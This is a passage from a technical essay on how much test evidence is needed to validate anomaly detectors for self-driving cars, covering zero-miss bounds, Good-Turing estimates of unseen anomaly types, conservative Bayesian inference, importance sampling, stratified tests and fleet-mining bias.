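|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveOSS | 3,759 | 16 | 99.9% | 83% |
| DriveOSS, snow only | 352 | 2 | 99.2% | 22% |
| LiDAR guided Small Obstacle | 491 | 2 | 99.4% | 22% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 99.1% | 69% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 97% | 97% |

Even a detector that found an anomaly in every DriveOSS sequence could therefore miss up to 17% of anomalies on new drives, and up to 78% in snow. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume the sequences are independent random draws from real traffic, but Yan and colleagues chose the routes and placed some of the objects themselves. The last column can be too pessimistic. RoadObstacle21 has 31 types of obstacle in its eight scenes, so it provides more information than eight encounters if misses depend mainly on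 the object rather than the road.

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains between observations once a car has driven ten metres. That may be reasonable for ordinary driving, but a single approach to a chain from 60 metres away would then count as six separate encounters.

### Anomaly types that nobody has seen yet

If the test encounters are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet, the zero-miss bound also covers new types of anomaly, but it limits only the overall miss rate. A detector that always misses a type that makes up 0.5% of encounters still has a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A staged test covers only the types someone has thought of. It is therefore useful to know how many future encounters will involve a type that has never occurred before.

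The Good-Turing method estimates this from the types that have occurred exactly once. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an encounter is of type $i$. After $n$ encounters, the chance that the next one is of a new type is, on average,

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The expected number of types seen exactly once is

$$E[f_1]=\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Dividing this by $n$ gives almost the same sum as before, so $f_1/n$ estimates the chance of a new type. Intuitively, if one encounter is removed from the record at random, its type is new to the remaining record only if it occurred once, which has probability $f_1/n$.

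Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 encounters with anomalies, and 12 types of anomaly appeared only once. An estimated 12/200, or about 6%, of future encounters will involve a new type. If the detector catches 99% of anomalies of types already seen but only half of those of new types, its overall detection rate is about $0.94\times99\%+0.06\times50\%\approx96\%$.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to states that appear too rarely in a dataset, for example fewer than five times. They also propose weighting each state by its risk, much as a danger-based metric weights misses. Their data come from body-worn movement sensors and hospital admissions, but one finding also matters for roads. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 states and raised the estimated share of poorly covered ones. Similarly, a road dataset may contain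 many chains but none at bumper height at night. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the types are defined, and the definitions should at least separate cases that a detector could treat differently.

### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, compares two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its manufacturer tests it for a billion miles, so it meets about 1,000 surprises during testing.

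In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise. Each occurs about ten times during the test, so with luck the manufacturer can fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. The second world's distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds together account for much of the risk.

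The Good-Turing estimate could distinguish these worlds. It would be close to zero in the first and about 99% in the second, because about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the second would be of a kind seen only once.

Nobody has shown which of them real roads resemble more. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones to reach high confidence under ISO 21448 may cost too much. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect admitted this by relying on remote assistants. Remote assistance works only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help, a problem he considers far from solved.

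Koopman's calculation is an argument against fixing surprises one at a time. A general detector of unfamiliar situations doesn't need a separate fix for each kind, and a heavy tail is less of an obstacle to testing it. If a detector warned of all 1,000 surprises in the second world, its detection rate would be at least 99.7% by the zero-miss bound, even though 99% of the kinds of surprise had never occurred. The bound holds only if the surprises are independent and nobody used them to develop the detector.

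### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-miss bound ignores everything known about a detector before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, which is more than most assessors can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and a tiny minimum below which the rate can't fall. The method then considers every distribution that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the result. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$, for a $p$ above $\varepsilon$, is

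$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's 275 million miles, assuming a goal of making cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs only 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as humans, while an assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

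The same formula works for a detector. Suppose the goal was a miss rate of 0.1%, and the claim is a miss rate of at most 1%. By this reference's calculation, an assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the detector meets the goal needs 83 encounters without a miss to support the claim, and one who is 10% confident needs 569. Starting at 90% is hard to justify, though. A high AUROC on a public benchmark is not enough, because results change so much from one dataset to another. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test.

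*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to a driving monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. It examines how many further correct decisions would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who knew which kind of failure had occurred needed about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as one who knew only that the monitor had failed. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a log that omits the kind of failure can make a monitor look more reliable than the evidence justifies.

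Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) had studied this problem for software in general in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero. A poor monitor would also produce a very long run without failures if conditions stayed easy for a long time.

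A more basic objection to all mileage calculations is that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman (2025) points out in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One of the researchers behind the conservative Bayesian work accepted this in the same discussion, but replied that the idealised calculation is still a useful check. If a company has too little data to support its claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

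Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous needs about 19 million further miles there. An assessor who is only 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes an example in which 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting gave 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raised this to only about 90%, and more of them would have added little.

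### Ways to need less data

Staging encounters is the most direct way to get more of them. A team can probably stage 299 encounters with obstacles in a few weeks, instead of driving 3 million km to meet that many. The result applies to real traffic only if the objects, approaches and conditions resemble those a vehicle would meet there, and 299 approaches to the same foam obstacle test only one object.

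Importance sampling in simulation makes dangerous cases more common and then corrects for it. If a case $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the simulator, each miss counts $p(x)/q(x)$ times:

$$\hat m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\text{miss}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 1% of real encounters happen at night, but a tester simulates 500 at night and 500 by day. The detector misses 50 of the night encounters and one of the day encounters. Each night miss has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the day miss has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the estimated miss rate is (1 + 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.3%. If 5% of real encounters happened at night, the same results would give 0.69%. The tester must therefore know the real frequencies, and the simulated encounters must be valid substitutes for real ones. The estimate leaves out any type of anomaly that the simulator never produces.

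*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) reduces the number of driving tests by letting each passed case count for similar cases. Harder cases count for a smaller range of similar cases. The method assumes that a system that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. This assumption is doubtful for OOD detectors, since zooming in on an ostrich was enough to change one detector's score considerably.

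In a stratified test, the tester divides encounters into groups, such as day and night, and measures the miss rate in each. The overall miss rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of real encounters. Stratifying ensures that rare conditions get enough tests, but each group needs its own sample. Showing 99% detection separately in five kinds of weather takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 encounters without a miss. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for a perception component, reports an error rate of 5.2% in 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% in 67 crowded ones. The upper bounds at 99% confidence were 6.7% and 11.0%. The crowded frames had the higher bound, despite their lower measured rate, because there were so few of them.

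The groups' shares must also be accurate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the conditions that trigger failures usually depend on the scenario. If 10% of encounters happen at night and 10% in rain, the share on rainy nights could be anything from 0% to 10%. A tester who multiplied the two shares to get 1% might greatly underestimate the risk.

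A manufacturer could also use two detectors and test each to a lower standard. If each independently misses 10% of anomalies, both miss the same anomaly only 1% of the time, and 36 encounters without a miss for each detector would be enough to support the claim. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of even their most diverse image classifiers had a correlation of almost 0.6. With a correlation of 0.6, both detectors would miss the same anomaly 6.4% of the time. Using different sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough to allow the full reduction in testing. The experiments used small pictures of digits, letters and everyday objects, so the correlation for road anomalies could be quite different.

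Fleet mining, or searching the recordings of many cars for anomalies, provides many real encounters. But the resulting dataset is biased if the search uses the detector under test. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 anomalies, the detector flags 600, and the cars upload only flagged scenes. The dataset then contains only anomalies that the detector found, so the detection rate appears to be 100% when it is really 60%. The Good-Turing estimate is also unreliable, because types that the detector always misses never enter the dataset.

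A second trigger, such as hard braking by a human driver, can reveal some of the misses. If drivers braked for 100 anomalies and the detector had flagged 60 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%. This assumes that whether a driver brakes for an anomaly is independent of whether the detector flags it. If drivers and the detector both tend to detect large, bright objects and miss thin grey chains, the estimate is too high. To avoid this bias, people would have to check a random sample of all recordings. At one anomaly per 10,000 km, nearly all of that sample would show ordinary road.
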